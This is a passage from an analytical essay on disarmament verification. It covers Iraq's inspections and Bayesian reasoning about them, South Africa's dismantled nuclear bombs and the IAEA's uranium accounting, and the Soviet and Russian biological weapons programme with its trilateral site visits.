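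The detection rate is itself a guess, and Iraq's record lowered it. UNSCOM had worked in Iraq for four years before Kamel's defection without learning that Iraq had filled warheads with biological agents. Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst, recalls in *Spies, Lies, and Weapons* that an earlier generation of intelligence analysts had also underestimated Iraq, thinking Saddam much further from a nuclear weapon than he was. Vice President Dick Cheney cited the Kamel affair as a reminder that defectors often revealed more than inspectors did.

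A truthful confession could therefore raise suspicion even if it contained nothing about existing weapons. For example, after three clean inspections, the outsider's belief that the target still has weapons has fallen to 23 per cent. If the target then confesses to a large past programme that the inspectors missed, and the outsider cuts the assumed detection rate from a half to a tenth, the same three inspections justify a belief of 63 per cent.

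Missing paperwork did similar damage. Suppose a state that had destroyed its weapons would have good records of it 90 per cent of the time, while a state still hiding weapons could produce convincing papers only 20 per cent of the time. Missing records are then eight times as likely if the state is hiding weapons (80 per cent against 10). An outsider who put the chance of hidden weapons at 23 per cent after three clean inspections would, on learning that the records were missing, go back to 70 per cent, the estimate before the inspections.

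The weak point is the assumption that an innocent state would probably have records. That is reasonable for a government that disarms openly, and even South Africa, which dismantled its bombs in secret, had records to show inspectors later. Blix made a similar assumption when he pointed to Iraq's efficient bureaucracy. But Iraq had destroyed papers to hide that the weapons had ever existed, so it would probably have lacked records whether or not it still had weapons. If an innocent Iraq also had an 80 per cent chance of lacking records, their absence is no evidence either way, and the belief stays at 23 per cent.

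American analysts made this kind of mistake with other evidence. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell played the UN an intercepted order from one Iraqi commander to another to remove references to "nerve agents", and presented it as concealment. The Pentagon later studied Iraqi records and judged that Powell and the intelligence agencies had misread the order, according to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts*. A government clearing out the remains of an old programme before inspectors arrived might give the same order.

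The CIA came to a similar conclusion about its own work in a 2006 review, which the National Security Archive (2012) later obtained. The agency blamed its analysts for failing to look at Iraq's behaviour "through an Iraqi prism", as that of a paranoid dictatorship.

Better inference might not have prevented the war. A post on the academic blog Duck of Minerva argues that the United States invaded mainly to stop a suspected nuclear programme, which it thought would shift power towards Iraq quickly and substantially. On this view, suspicion can be enough for war even without misperception. A government that thinks leaving weapons in place is ten times as bad as fighting a needless war will attack whenever it puts the chance that the weapons exist above one in eleven. If it starts at 70 per cent, it would need five clean inspections to fall below that level if each inspection finds existing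 weapons half the time, and thirty if each finds them a tenth of the time. But the argument depends on nuclear weapons, the one area in which inspectors had closed their list of disarmament questions by 1998.

### The cheater's dilemma

In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) describes a dilemma Iraq had created for itself. Both further revelations and continued denial made the end of sanctions less likely. Iraq faced this dilemma because its first declarations were false, which made every correction an admission of guilt. Corrections could also anger the United States and embarrass Iraq's friends on the Security Council, so Saddam's advisers kept looking for the smallest admission that would be enough.

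Braut-Hegghammer also argues that Saddam could not fully control what his officials said and did, which political scientists call a principal-agent problem. A subordinate who had hidden documents in 1991 on his superiors' orders could not be sure that handing them over later was safe, even after Saddam authorised it. Saddam was unpredictable and might punish an official who produced an embarrassing file. In August 1995 Saddam ordered full cooperation, yet Iraqi officials went on behaving as if they had something to hide, according to *Cheater's Dilemma*, the Belfer Center's notice for a seminar she gave.

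The recordings support the idea that no one in Baghdad knew everything about the weapons programmes. At the May 1995 meeting, Kamel told Saddam that the nuclear programme still had an unannounced problem and some of its working teams were "not known to anyone". After Kamel defected, even the most senior leaders did not know how much he could reveal. Officials in such a system can mislead each other as well as inspectors. A minister who asks for a full account gets whatever his subordinates think is safe to tell him, and may then pass on a false declaration in good faith.

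Pauly accepts this account but thinks it blames Iraqi mismanagement too much. In his view, the coercers prolonged the dilemma by punishing Iraq for its admissions and never showing that honesty would end the punishment. He points out that Iraq became much more open as soon as Kamel had told the UN most of what Iraq had left to disclose. This is good evidence that fear of revealing new information had held the leadership back. That fear doesn't explain why officials were evasive after the order to cooperate, which Braut-Hegghammer's account explains better.

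### Whether Saddam wanted to keep Iran guessing

After the invasion, a popular explanation was that Saddam had deliberately kept the world in doubt to deter Iran. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, worked out when such a policy would make sense. In their model, a small power can try to build advanced weapons in secret. It then decides whether to admit inspectors, and a big power decides whether to attack. Inspections in the model are cheap and always accurate.

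Let a be the big power's gain from attacking an unarmed country, c the extra cost of attacking if the country is armed, and e the harm it expects from leaving an armed country alone. If it puts the chance of weapons at p, attacking is worth a − pc on average and holding back is worth −pe. It attacks when

a > p(c − e).

Suppose c is 10, e is 4 and p is 0.7. The big power then attacks only if it expects to gain more than 4.2. If inspectors prove that the country is unarmed, p falls to zero and any gain is enough. Doubt therefore protects the small power, even if it has no weapons, from every attacker whose gain lies between 0 and 4.2. Baliga and Sjöström call such attackers opportunists. They show that ambiguity can be good for both sides, because a country that doubt protects has less reason to arm. Forcing inspections on that country removes the protection and can lead it to start a weapons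 programme.

Doubt becomes dangerous when the big power fears that the ruler is reckless and might share his weapons with terrorists. If e rises to 16, the threshold drops to −4.2, and the big power will attack because of the doubt, even if the war would otherwise leave it worse off. This fear also changes what silence means. In Grossman's argument, only firms with the worst news stay silent, but here a country may hide weapons that would deter an attacker, because revealing them might make its ruler look reckless.

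Baliga and Sjöström model a single adversary, but Iraq had at least two. Doubt about Iraq's weapons could make Iran more cautious but the United States more likely to invade, especially after the attacks of September 2001. Saddam may have seen only the effect on Iran. He thought the CIA was much better at spying than it was, according to The Vindicator's *The CIA misread Saddam*, so he may have assumed that Washington already knew the weapons were gone.

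There is some direct evidence of a bluff. Baliga and Sjöström cite a study of captured records, which found that Saddam told his inner circle that Iraq had no such weapons but "flatly rejected" a proposal to remove all doubt, because he thought it would encourage his enemies to attack. *Beware of Dog*, an essay in the Yale Review of International Studies, uses his interrogation transcripts to argue that deterring Iran is a feasible explanation. Duelfer's team called Iran the main motive for Saddam's weapons policy, but it was referring to his wish to have weapons again one day, which does not show that he pretended to have them already.

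In the recordings, Pauly found repeated fear of what the United States would do with each new admission, but no new evidence that Saddam was bluffing regional rivals. A bluff could explain why Iraq kept inspectors out from 1998 to 2002, but not the boxes at the chicken farm, or why Iraq let inspectors return in 2002 and hurried to find them evidence.

Baliga and Sjöström's model is also hard to apply to Iraq because they assume that a country can end the doubt whenever it chooses, by letting in inspectors who will certainly report the truth. By the mid-1990s Iraq no longer had that option, since it had destroyed the weapons and records that could have settled the matter. Saddam may well have seen some benefit in Iran's uncertainty, but that was probably not the main reason the inspectors could not clear him.

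Saddam also had reasons unrelated to Iran for obstructing inspectors. A list of former weapons sites could be used to choose bombing targets, and the search for concealed documents led inspectors to the organisations that protected him personally. Pauly finds this explanation most convincing for the period after 1998, by which time the United States was openly seeking to remove him from power.

### Whether full compliance would have ended the sanctions

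From the start, American policy mixed disarmament with other aims. In 1991 Iraq was blocking inspectors and killing its own citizens, and the United States responded to both by insisting that sanctions stay, according to *The Gulf War's Afterlife* (2021). Because the aims were mixed, Iraq could not tell which change in its conduct would bring sanctions relief, which is the problem Pauly warns about.

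For a few years Iraqi leaders still thought that sanctions relief was possible. In November 1993, after two years of refusing, they accepted long-term monitoring of their factories, hoping the Council would lift the sanctions immediately, but it did not. France and Russia favoured easing them in steps to reward partial compliance, while the United States and Britain insisted on complete disarmament first. Saddam tried to exploit the split in October 1994 by massing troops near Kuwait, but this only helped the United States maintain support for the sanctions.

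In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said that the United States disagreed with countries that wanted sanctions to end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons of mass destruction, and she called for a new government in Baghdad. Her remarks left little doubt that disarming would not be enough to end the sanctions. In October 1998 Congress made the overthrow of Saddam official US policy. Saddam and his advisers followed these statements closely. Rolf Ekéus, who had led UNSCOM until 1997, later said that his approach could work only if the UN could credibly lift the sanctions once Iraq was clean, and that doing so would have been too politically damaging for American leaders.

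Albright's position went beyond Resolution 687, under which the ban on Iraqi exports would lapse once the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed. But the United States could veto that agreement, so from 1997 at the latest, full compliance would almost certainly not have ended the sanctions while Saddam ruled. The earlier years are harder to judge because Iraq lied about its biological programme until 1995, so nobody found out how the Council would have treated a complete and honest declaration. Such a declaration in 1991, while inspectors could still count the weapons, would at least have given France and Russia a much stronger case for lifting the sanctions.

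Meanwhile, Iraq's defiance was beginning to work. Duelfer's team thought that by the end of 1999, a year after the inspectors left, the limits on Iraq's oil exports and the trade embargo were both close to ending in practice. Other countries were losing interest in enforcing the sanctions, even though Iraq had not satisfied anyone about its weapons.

In 2002 a much larger threat led Saddam to readmit the inspectors, although he had no credible promise that this would spare him. Pauly concedes that his theory fails to explain this decision. By then Iraq had little left to give up. President George W. Bush had said in April that he had made up his mind that Saddam "needs to go", and in March 2003 he said privately that US forces would go in even if Saddam left the country. Pauly concludes that nothing Saddam could have done would have prevented the invasion. That may be too strong, because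 convincing proof of disarmament would have made it harder for Bush to win support at home and abroad, but his remarks suggest that such proof would not have changed his own mind.

Bush later recalled wondering why Saddam, if he had no weapons, would accept a war he was almost certain to lose. This is puzzling only if Saddam could have avoided the war by proving that he had none, and Iraqi officials did not believe he could. When Blix and the head of the IAEA went to Baghdad in February 2003 to plead for more openness, an Iraqi official who dealt with the inspectors told Blix that the war was "a done deal". After the invasion, captured Iraqi scientists were surprised when a former American inspector asked them about the old discrepancies in weapons quantities, because they had assumed that the questions were never serious.

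## South Africa, 1989–1993: bombs dismantled first and disclosed later

Like Iraq, South Africa took its weapons apart in secret and destroyed most of the papers describing them. It admitted to having had nuclear bombs only afterwards, in March 1993. Yet the IAEA largely accepted its account within six months. South Africa had kept its records of the bomb uranium, and inspectors could compare these with the uranium itself.

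### From the order to the announcement

By late 1989 South Africa had six completed nuclear devices and parts of a seventh. They were simple gun-type bombs, which fire one piece of uranium into another. Stumpf (1995), who chaired the committee that oversaw the dismantling, describes the strategy behind them. South Africa would at first neither confirm nor deny that it had the bomb. If its territory was threatened, it might tell the United States and others privately. If they still did not step in, it might announce the bomb or test one. The government held disclosure in reserve as a threat and never used it.

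F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and soon ordered a study of how to dismantle the bombs. The dates below come from Stumpf and from the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the agency's report on its work in South Africa.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 1989 | De Klerk approves dismantling in principle |
| 26 February 1990 | He gives the order in writing |
| July 1990 | Work starts on the first device |
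| 10 July 1991 | South Africa joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as a state without nuclear weapons |
| 6 September 1991 | The last bomb uranium goes back to the Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC), which had made it |
| 16 September 1991 | An agreement giving the IAEA oversight of all the country's nuclear material takes effect |
| 30 October 1991 | South Africa declares its nuclear material and facilities |
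| 17–23 March 1993 | Officials destroy documents on the weapons |
| 24 March 1993 | De Klerk tells parliament about the programme |

De Klerk said that South Africa had fully dismantled the bombs before joining the treaty. That was probably an overstatement, because the last uranium left the weapons makers eight weeks after South Africa joined. Robert Kelley, an American weapons engineer who examined the programme for the IAEA, writes in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (2020) that the bombs stayed in storage until 1993, intact except for their uranium, "as a hedge" in case the government wanted to restart. But they could not explode without uranium, and the uranium was under inspection from late 1991.

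The declaration of October 1991 listed hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium, the kind used in bombs, but did not mention any bombs. Stumpf argues that the omission was legal because the treaty applied only from the day South Africa joined. He adds that the IAEA's member states had asked the agency to check whether South Africa had declared all its nuclear material and facilities, not to look into programmes that had already ended. In September 1992, while the bombs were still secret, the agency's team reported no evidence that the declaration was incomplete. On Stumpf's reading of the rules, the team's report was correct, even though the declaration left out what outsiders most wanted to know.

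### Why South Africa gave up the bombs

Stumpf's main explanation is that the threat had receded, which left the bombs superfluous and a potential liability. NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types* cites Namibia's independence, the dissolution of the Soviet Union, and the departure of Cuban forces from Angola, where South Africa had been fighting them. The dates fit only partly, because de Klerk approved the dismantling before Namibia became independent in 1990 and two years before the Soviet Union dissolved. But Angola already had a ceasefire, and Namibian independence was in sight.

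The government had also lost some enthusiasm for the bombs earlier. In September 1985 it capped the programme at seven devices, although Stumpf says the country's situation had not noticeably improved. Engineers spent much of the 1980s fixing a safety defect. Kelley thinks the bombs were of little military use in a war fought across open country, and that the armed forces may have seen them as a burden. The armed forces did not object when de Klerk ended the programme.

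Outside pressure had mixed results. In August 1977 foreign governments discovered that South Africa was preparing an underground test in the Kalahari desert. Under heavy pressure from them, South Africa abandoned the site but kept building bombs. The United States had stopped supplying fuel for a South African research reactor in 1976, and it held South Africa's advance payment until 1981. Stumpf argues that such measures pushed the country towards the bomb and deprived the United States of what little leverage it had.

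Stumpf's argument depends on when the weapons programme began. He says that the work was officially for peaceful explosions, such as in mining, until about 1977, which would put the fuel cut-off before the decision to build weapons. The IAEA found that the prime minister had approved a limited nuclear deterrent in 1974. A US intelligence report quoted in *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, gives 1973. If either earlier date is right, the cut-off may have hardened the government's resolve but did not start the programme. Stumpf also ran the AEC, which lost the fuel, so he had reason to blame Washington.

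Sanctions may have done more to encourage South Africa to disarm once it began to reform. Much of the world was punishing it for apartheid, so the government expected little reward for giving up its bombs without political reform. This is the entanglement problem that Pauly describes. Stumpf says joining the NPT without such reform would have been "worthless". Joining offered more benefits as foreign governments recognised the reforms.

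Some people suspect that the white government did not want to leave the bombs to the African National Congress (ANC), which was likely to win a free election. The National Interest's *Why South Africa Built Nuclear Weapons and Gave Up Nuclear Weapons* says de Klerk denied this but doubts that his security officials agreed with him. People sometimes cite the government's destruction of documents as evidence. South African History Online puts the number destroyed at about 12,000 and says the step was later seen as an attempt to stop a successor from rebuilding the bomb. The motive is plausible, but this evidence for it is weak, because any government abandoning nuclear weapons has good reason to destroy the designs, and the IAEA itself asked South Africa to destroy what was left.

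Foreign governments had for years urged South Africa to join the NPT, but de Klerk gave up the bombs when they had lost most of their value to his government. The dismantling therefore does not look like a compelled withdrawal.

Pressure probably played a larger part in the disclosure. Kelley calls it voluntary, and South Africa had no legal duty to make it. He says the government expected to lose power soon and wanted independent confirmation that the programme was over. But outsiders had already guessed where the declared uranium came from, and inspectors were working through two decades of plant records. Stumpf complains of "a lot of unnecessary international pressure" during that investigation. Outsiders knew that South Africa had the answer and could assume the worst if it stayed silent, as in Grossman's argument about firms. By 1993 it had little secrecy left to lose, and admitting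 to the dismantled bombs was better than leaving people to wonder whether it still had some.

### Balancing the uranium

The IAEA had to work out whether South Africa had made more bomb uranium than it had declared. In November 1991 the agency appointed a team of senior inspectors, who started with the Y Plant, the pilot enrichment plant where the AEC had made the uranium.

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need. An enrichment plant divides it into a small enriched stream and a large depleted one, called tails. The plant does not create or destroy any uranium-235, so the amounts must balance:

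uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the enriched product + uranium-235 in the tails + losses

If the right-hand side is too small, either the measurements are wrong or some of the product is missing. In 1992 the team found an apparent mismatch between the two sides at both the Y Plant and a larger plant that made fuel for power stations.

The tails made the Y Plant's balance especially hard. They filled more than 270 cylinders and contained far more uranium-235 than the bomb material did, according to Stumpf. Because tails are worth little, nobody had mixed the contents evenly or measured them accurately.

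Suppose, for example, that a plant has taken in 200 tonnes of natural uranium containing 1,400 kilograms of uranium-235. Its operator declares 400 kilograms of uranium-235 in the enriched product. That leaves 1,000 kilograms in almost 200 tonnes of tails, which would therefore be about 0.5 per cent uranium-235.

| Error in the measured share of uranium-235 in the tails | Resulting error in the balance |
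|---|---|
| 0.005 percentage points | 10 kg |
| 0.01 percentage points | 20 kg |
| 0.05 percentage points | 100 kg |

The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb. In this example, mistaking 0.50 per cent for 0.55 per cent could hide enough uranium for four bombs, or make that much seem to be missing when it was not.

The team made four more visits and went back through the operating records with AEC officials, period by period, which greatly reduced the Y Plant's discrepancy. In September 1993 the IAEA reported that it was "reasonable to conclude" that the plant's output matched its feed, given the normal uncertainties in such old data. It gave no figure for the remaining gap. It had put off work on the larger plant's discrepancy because that plant was designed to make only low-enriched fuel.

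### How much the plant could have made

If South Africa had secretly fed extra uranium into the Y Plant and hidden the resulting output, the declared feed would still have matched the declared output. The team therefore also estimated how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced in its lifetime.

For this they needed to know when the plant had been running and how well. Stumpf's history shows that it ran irregularly. The AEC withdrew its first highly enriched uranium in January 1978. In August 1979 a chemical reaction inside it destroyed much of the gas and shut the plant down, and highly enriched output did not resume until July 1981. For seven months in 1986 the plant made power-station fuel instead. It closed in February 1990.

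On those dates, the plant was making bomb-grade or similar material for about 115 of 145 months. An inspector who assumed it ran without interruption would overestimate production by about a quarter and might suspect South Africa of hiding the difference. But a government could also invent a breakdown to hide uranium. The team examined thousands of records, including those from the shutdowns, and technical reports on the plant's unusual chemical losses. They concluded that the amount the plant could have produced was consistent with what South Africa had declared.

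The estimate still depended on records the AEC had written itself. Forging them would have been hard, because thousands of entries had to agree with one another, with the chemistry of the plant and with the uranium in storage. A second, secret enrichment plant would not have shown up in either calculation. The IAEA could say only that it had no information suggesting any undeclared facilities.

### Following the uranium through the weapons programme

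After de Klerk's speech, the inspectors could also trace the uranium used in the bombs. The AEC had supplied it to Armscor, the state arms company, which built the weapons. The inspectors compared the two organisations' records of transfers and returns, and concluded that all the highly enriched uranium was back at the AEC by the time inspections began. The physicist Wynand Mouton, whom South Africa had appointed as an independent auditor, had monitored its return.

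The IAEA team made three visits between April and August 1993 to examine the weapons work and interview the people who had run it. They went to the factories, storage vaults and explosives ranges, and to an abandoned coal mine where the army had once kept the first device. South Africa granted every request for access, including requests to see sites the inspectors had chosen. Armscor had kept logbooks on how it built each weapon, so the team could match the serial numbers in them with surviving parts and with handwritten lists of what workers had taken apart. In July, inspectors watched workers fill the two Kalahari test shafts with sand and concrete.

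At a range near Potchefstroom where engineers had tested explosives, inspectors picked up a metal fragment that turned out to carry traces of highly enriched uranium. The finding could have caused trouble, because nobody had declared using any there. The inspectors asked about the test without revealing what they had found, and the South Africans explained that they had machined the metal on the same lathes as the bomb uranium. Their answer was more persuasive than a prepared excuse because they apparently did not know why the inspectors were asking.

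Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos (1995) published the agency officials' own account of the work. Kelley cites it for the conclusion that the uranium was generally consistent with South Africa's declarations.

### Why inspectors believed South Africa

The uranium mattered most because its quantity is conserved, unlike the abilities of an AI model. The surviving records mattered almost as much. South Africa destroyed the designs but kept the production and transfer accounts, whereas Iraq had destroyed much of the evidence of its disarmament.

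The government also wanted inspectors to believe it, which proved little by itself because a government hiding bombs would want the same thing. South Africa gave stronger evidence by letting inspectors go to places and talk to people who could have exposed a lie. Many of the inspectors had come from Iraq and expected obstruction. Their hosts had watched the agency blow up buildings in Iraq and feared the same treatment. Kelley says both sides relaxed within a day or two.

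The inspectors agreed not to ask about the military systems for delivering the bombs. They also agreed not to investigate foreign suppliers, because people and companies still in South Africa could face prosecution for breaking sanctions. These limits offered a modest assurance that a full account of the bombs would not bring new punishment. South Africa was also allowed to keep its highly enriched uranium under inspection, and it later used some to make medical isotopes. Kelley (2023) points out in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that Libya and Iraq, which other governments trusted less, had to let foreigners remove their nuclear material.

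### What nobody could verify

The inspectors could measure uranium, but they had no way to track every copy of a drawing. During their visits, South Africa maintained that it had already destroyed all the weapons' components, drawings and computer software, according to an archive summary, *South Africa* (2023). In April 1993, however, the team saw some partly destroyed components and surviving drawings. Mouton had not supervised the destruction of technical papers. Kelley adds that the engineers in charge paid little attention to computer codes and spent little time on the AEC's own files. Nobody could rule out that someone had kept a copy, and the scientists still remembered much of what they had learned.

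South Africa's old bomb designs could help IAEA inspectors check its account, but they could also help someone build a bomb. The team recommended destroying any drawing, photograph or part that revealed important dimensions, and keeping the archive records for only three more months in case of further questions. Kelley later concluded that nobody should destroy evidence before experts have analysed it fully.

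South Africa said it had never kept records of the natural and depleted uranium used in experimental devices, because it regarded this as ordinary metal. It also said it had kept none on the dismantling of its first device, which it had built for a possible test. The team found no sign that substantial amounts of this uranium were missing, but it could not check the transfers. Natural and depleted uranium could not fuel a gun-type bomb, so the gap was less serious than missing bomb-grade uranium would have been.

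The limit on questions about foreign help left another gap. The IAEA's 1993 report says that in 1977 South Africa received some tritium, a gas that can make bombs more powerful, but it does not name the supplier, which Kelley identifies as Israel.

South Africa remained under special scrutiny for another decade. In 2004 inspectors revisited the main sites, found that the old equipment had gone to other industries, and ended the extra monitoring. In its statement for 2010, the agency listed South Africa for the first time among the countries where it had found no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities, according to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*.

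Historians can no longer check most of the detailed weapons findings of 1993. The IAEA kept the inspectors' notes and photographs confidential and then lost them. Some turned up in 2008, but a file clerk destroyed them the following year.

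## The Soviet and Russian biological weapons programme: an admission without access

Russia admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run a biological weapons programme. Unlike South Africa, which let inspectors into every site they asked to see, Russia never let British or American inspectors into the military laboratories that had led the programme. "The Trilateral Agreement", a chapter in VERTIC's *Verification Yearbook 2002*, is the fullest first-hand account of their attempts to inspect the programme. Its author, the British microbiologist David Kelly (not the Robert Kelley who examined South Africa's bombs), took part in all the visits.

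### Weapons work in civilian institutes

In the late 1960s Britain proposed a treaty to ban biological weapons, and in November 1969 the United States renounced its own. The Soviet Union opposed the treaty until 1971, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. The resulting Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975, with no inspectors and no procedure for checking compliance. The Soviet Union had begun to expand its programme enormously at about the time it signed, according to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

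In 1973 the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation under the Ministry of Health that did research, development and production for the weapons programme. The 15th Directorate, a small department of the General Staff, ran the military side. From 1984 the top priority of Biopreparat's institutes was to make plague and other germs resistant to Western antibiotics, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. By 1987 its plants could have made 200 kilograms of dried anthrax or plague bacteria a week if ordered to.

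The civilian cover worked partly because the treaty allows much of the same activity. It bans germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes (quoted in US State Department, 2025). A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine, so an inspector who finds anthrax there has to ask how much the laboratory makes and why, and rely heavily on the staff for the answers.

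### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military biological weapons plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. When the United States asked for an explanation the following year, the Soviet government said the victims had eaten meat from infected animals. The explanation was plausible because anthrax occurs naturally in livestock, and it persuaded some Western scientists. Soviet doctors were still defending it when they visited the United States in 1988.

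Autopsy evidence could have settled much earlier whether the victims caught anthrax from meat or from inhaled spores. Anthrax from meat usually attacks the gut, while inhaled spores attack the chest. The KGB confiscated hospital records, but two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, kept tissue samples and notes. In a 1993 study that required no access to the plant, they and two colleagues reported that 42 of the victims had the chest damage that inhaled spores cause. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al., 1994), which also required no access, mapped where the victims had been at the time. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military site, and livestock had died along the same line further out.

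The outbreak made Western governments suspicious, but they organised no joint response. Kelly writes that by the mid-1980s Britain and the United States had a good deal of intelligence suggesting that the Soviet Union was violating the treaty, though not enough to get their leaders' attention.

### Pasechnik's defection

Vladimir Pasechnik directed an institute in Leningrad, one of Biopreparat's four main research institutes. He defected to Britain in October 1989, according to a University of Maryland (2019) presentation on the programme. After talking to him, the British and Americans could name particular institutes and describe what each did. President George H. W. Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher took the information directly to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

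The United States and Britain confronted Gorbachev in private. Kelly says only that the turmoil of the Soviet Union's last years tended to moderate the pressure on it. The likely reason is that Bush and Thatcher were negotiating with Gorbachev over German unification and arms cuts, and a public accusation could have helped his opponents at home. A private approach also gave him a chance to end a violation he had inherited without confessing to it. Kelly describes considerable diplomatic and political pressure but mentions no specific penalty for refusing.

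Private pressure on a leader works only if the leader can make his officials obey. *The Soviet biological weapons program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012) concludes that Gorbachev tried to end the programme, but that Britain and the United States never obtained clear evidence that he succeeded.

### The visits of January 1991

In 1990 Gorbachev invited British and American experts to visit Biopreparat sites. The two sides then had to agree on the length of the visits, the size of the team, the vaccinations its members needed and the boundaries of each site. These talks gave the Soviet authorities time to clean up and prepare cover stories.

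The team visited four institutes in January 1991. It had chosen them because Pasechnik knew them well.

| Institute | What the visitors asked about | What the hosts said or did |
|---|---|---|
| Obolensk | Aerosol test chambers and plague laboratories | Refused entry to parts of the building, citing quarantine |
| Koltsovo | Smallpox | Technical staff admitted to research on it; senior officials then contradicted them |
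| Leningrad | Chambers for testing aerosols and explosions | Said they were for agricultural projects |
| Leningrad | Enclosed milling machines | Said they were for grinding salt |

The smallpox admission was especially serious, because by international agreement only two laboratories, in Moscow and Atlanta, were supposed to keep the virus.

The visitors found no single piece of conclusive evidence, but what they saw matched Pasechnik's account. Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat who had taken part in the visits as a Soviet official, reached the United States in the autumn of 1992 and confirmed that his side had deceived the visitors.

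### Yeltsin's admission and the Trilateral Statement

In April 1992, four months after the Soviet Union dissolved, President Boris Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged the offensive programme and ordered it dismantled. In May he told a Russian newspaper that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. He also gave up a right the Soviet Union had reserved in the 1920s to retaliate with biological weapons if attacked with them. The timing suggests that the change of government mattered more than the earlier visits, though they may also have encouraged the admission, as Kelly believes.

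Russia also had to declare its past work to the United Nations, using a form that treaty members had agreed on in 1991. The form covered only research and development since 1946, so a state could complete it correctly without disclosing how much its factories had been able to make. Kelly considered it too limited for judging the scale of a programme. Russia did not meet even these limited requirements, according to the State Department, which calls its declarations since 1992 "incomplete and misleading" and says they have never mentioned the military's sites.

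Further information from defectors about continuing work at Pasechnik's old institute prompted the British foreign secretary and the US deputy secretary of state to send Russia a formal protest on 22 August 1992. Officials from the three countries met in Moscow less than three weeks later and issued a joint statement on 14 September. In it, Russia agreed to allow visits to any non-military biological site at any time, subject to protection for commercial secrets, and promised information on how it had dismantled the programme.

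The statement also recorded that Russia had stopped offensive research, dismantled its production lines and closed its test sites. Britain and the United States endorsed these claims although nobody had verified them. They had to negotiate access to military sites after Russia had already received public credit for these steps.

The inquiry Yeltsin ordered into the Leningrad institute took place that November. The Russian academics on the panel mostly watched while the British and American observers asked the questions, and the panel concluded that the institute was doing nothing improper.

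In October 1993 and January 1994, British and American teams made four more site visits, including a second one to Obolensk. At the other three sites they found signs of weapons work since 1975, including space for weapon-filling machines and large production lines in buildings hardened against attack. Suspicious organisations operated next door to two of these sites. Russia would open those premises only if the visitors gave up another site on their list.

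### How reciprocity ended the visits

Gorbachev's invitation had asked for nothing in return, but by late 1990 Soviet officials expected to inspect Western sites as well. Kelly thinks this helped them win over their institute directors, who were shocked at having to show secret buildings to foreigners. It also let them make accusations of their own, as the Soviet Union had long done. From 1949 it had falsely accused the United States of using biological weapons, according to the congressional testimony *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014).

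The exchange began as an inquiry into the Soviet Union alone, but each side ended up making eight visits. The British and American teams saw only non-military sites in the Soviet Union and Russia. Soviet and Russian teams made seven visits in the United States and one in Britain. By Kelly's count, three of the four American sites they saw in 1991 were military. There they found derelict weapons-filling lines and old storage bunkers from the programme that had ended in 1969, and they claimed that the United States had kept a capability in reserve.

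The visits to private companies did the most lasting damage, because they made it harder to check any country, not just the suspected violator the arrangement was meant to check. In February 1994 a Russian team inspected two sites belonging to the drug maker Pfizer, which feared for its commercial secrets and agreed only after Vice President Al Gore intervened. The American drug industry then turned against such inspections. Kelly says its opposition contributed to the US decision in 2001 to reject a draft agreement that would have added verification to the Biological Weapons Convention.

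The talks ended without being formally broken off. In April 1994 the British and Americans gave Russia a confidential account of their own former programmes. Russia did not reciprocate, and its presentation that October fell well short of what the other two governments expected. The three governments never agreed on how to visit military sites. In April 1996 Russia's foreign minister wrote to the US secretary of state, who did not reply.

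### Admitting as little as possible

Yeltsin could blame the programme on the Soviet Union, which no longer existed. Iraq could blame only Hussein Kamel, and Libya later presented its disarmament as a free choice. Disclosure is unusually easy for a leader who can blame a former government, because he can appear honest and claim credit for stopping the work. But Yeltsin's break with the Soviet past was less complete than it sounded, since he had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region during the 1979 anthrax outbreak there.

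This kind of admission also makes later ones harder. Once Yeltsin had said the programme was Soviet and had ended, Russia could not admit to continuing work without accepting the blame itself. According to Kelly, many of the people who had directed the illegal research still ran the same institutes a decade later. A complete account would therefore have exposed officials the government had chosen to keep.

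Describing the work as defensive also saves face and is harder to disprove. A biodefence expert told Young (2026, *Russia says lab worker didn’t die of plague*) that civilian institutes set up to fight plague prevented outbreaks but also supported the Soviet weapons programme. Both activities need live plague bacteria and people trained to handle them.

This history made outsiders suspicious when an employee of the plague institute in Irkutsk died of severe pneumonia on 2 October 2026. Russia reported that tests had found no dangerous germs and that no laboratory accident had occurred, but WHO's *Pneumonia of undetermined etiology* (2026) notes that the dead woman still had no confirmed diagnosis. WHO asked Russia for details five times, and officials repeated their public statement each time, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by UNN's *The Russian Federation refused to disclose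 data to the WHO* (2026). The United States sent a diplomatic protest calling for more openness. The death is not evidence of weapons work, but the institute's links with the Defence Ministry give other governments a reason to want evidence beyond Russia's own statements.

### What defectors could and could not reveal

Pasechnik and Alibek told the West things that the Soviet Union had concealed from every inspector and diplomat. Their accounts also gave visitors something to check their hosts' explanations against. Without Pasechnik, a visitor to Leningrad might have believed the hosts' story about grinding salt.

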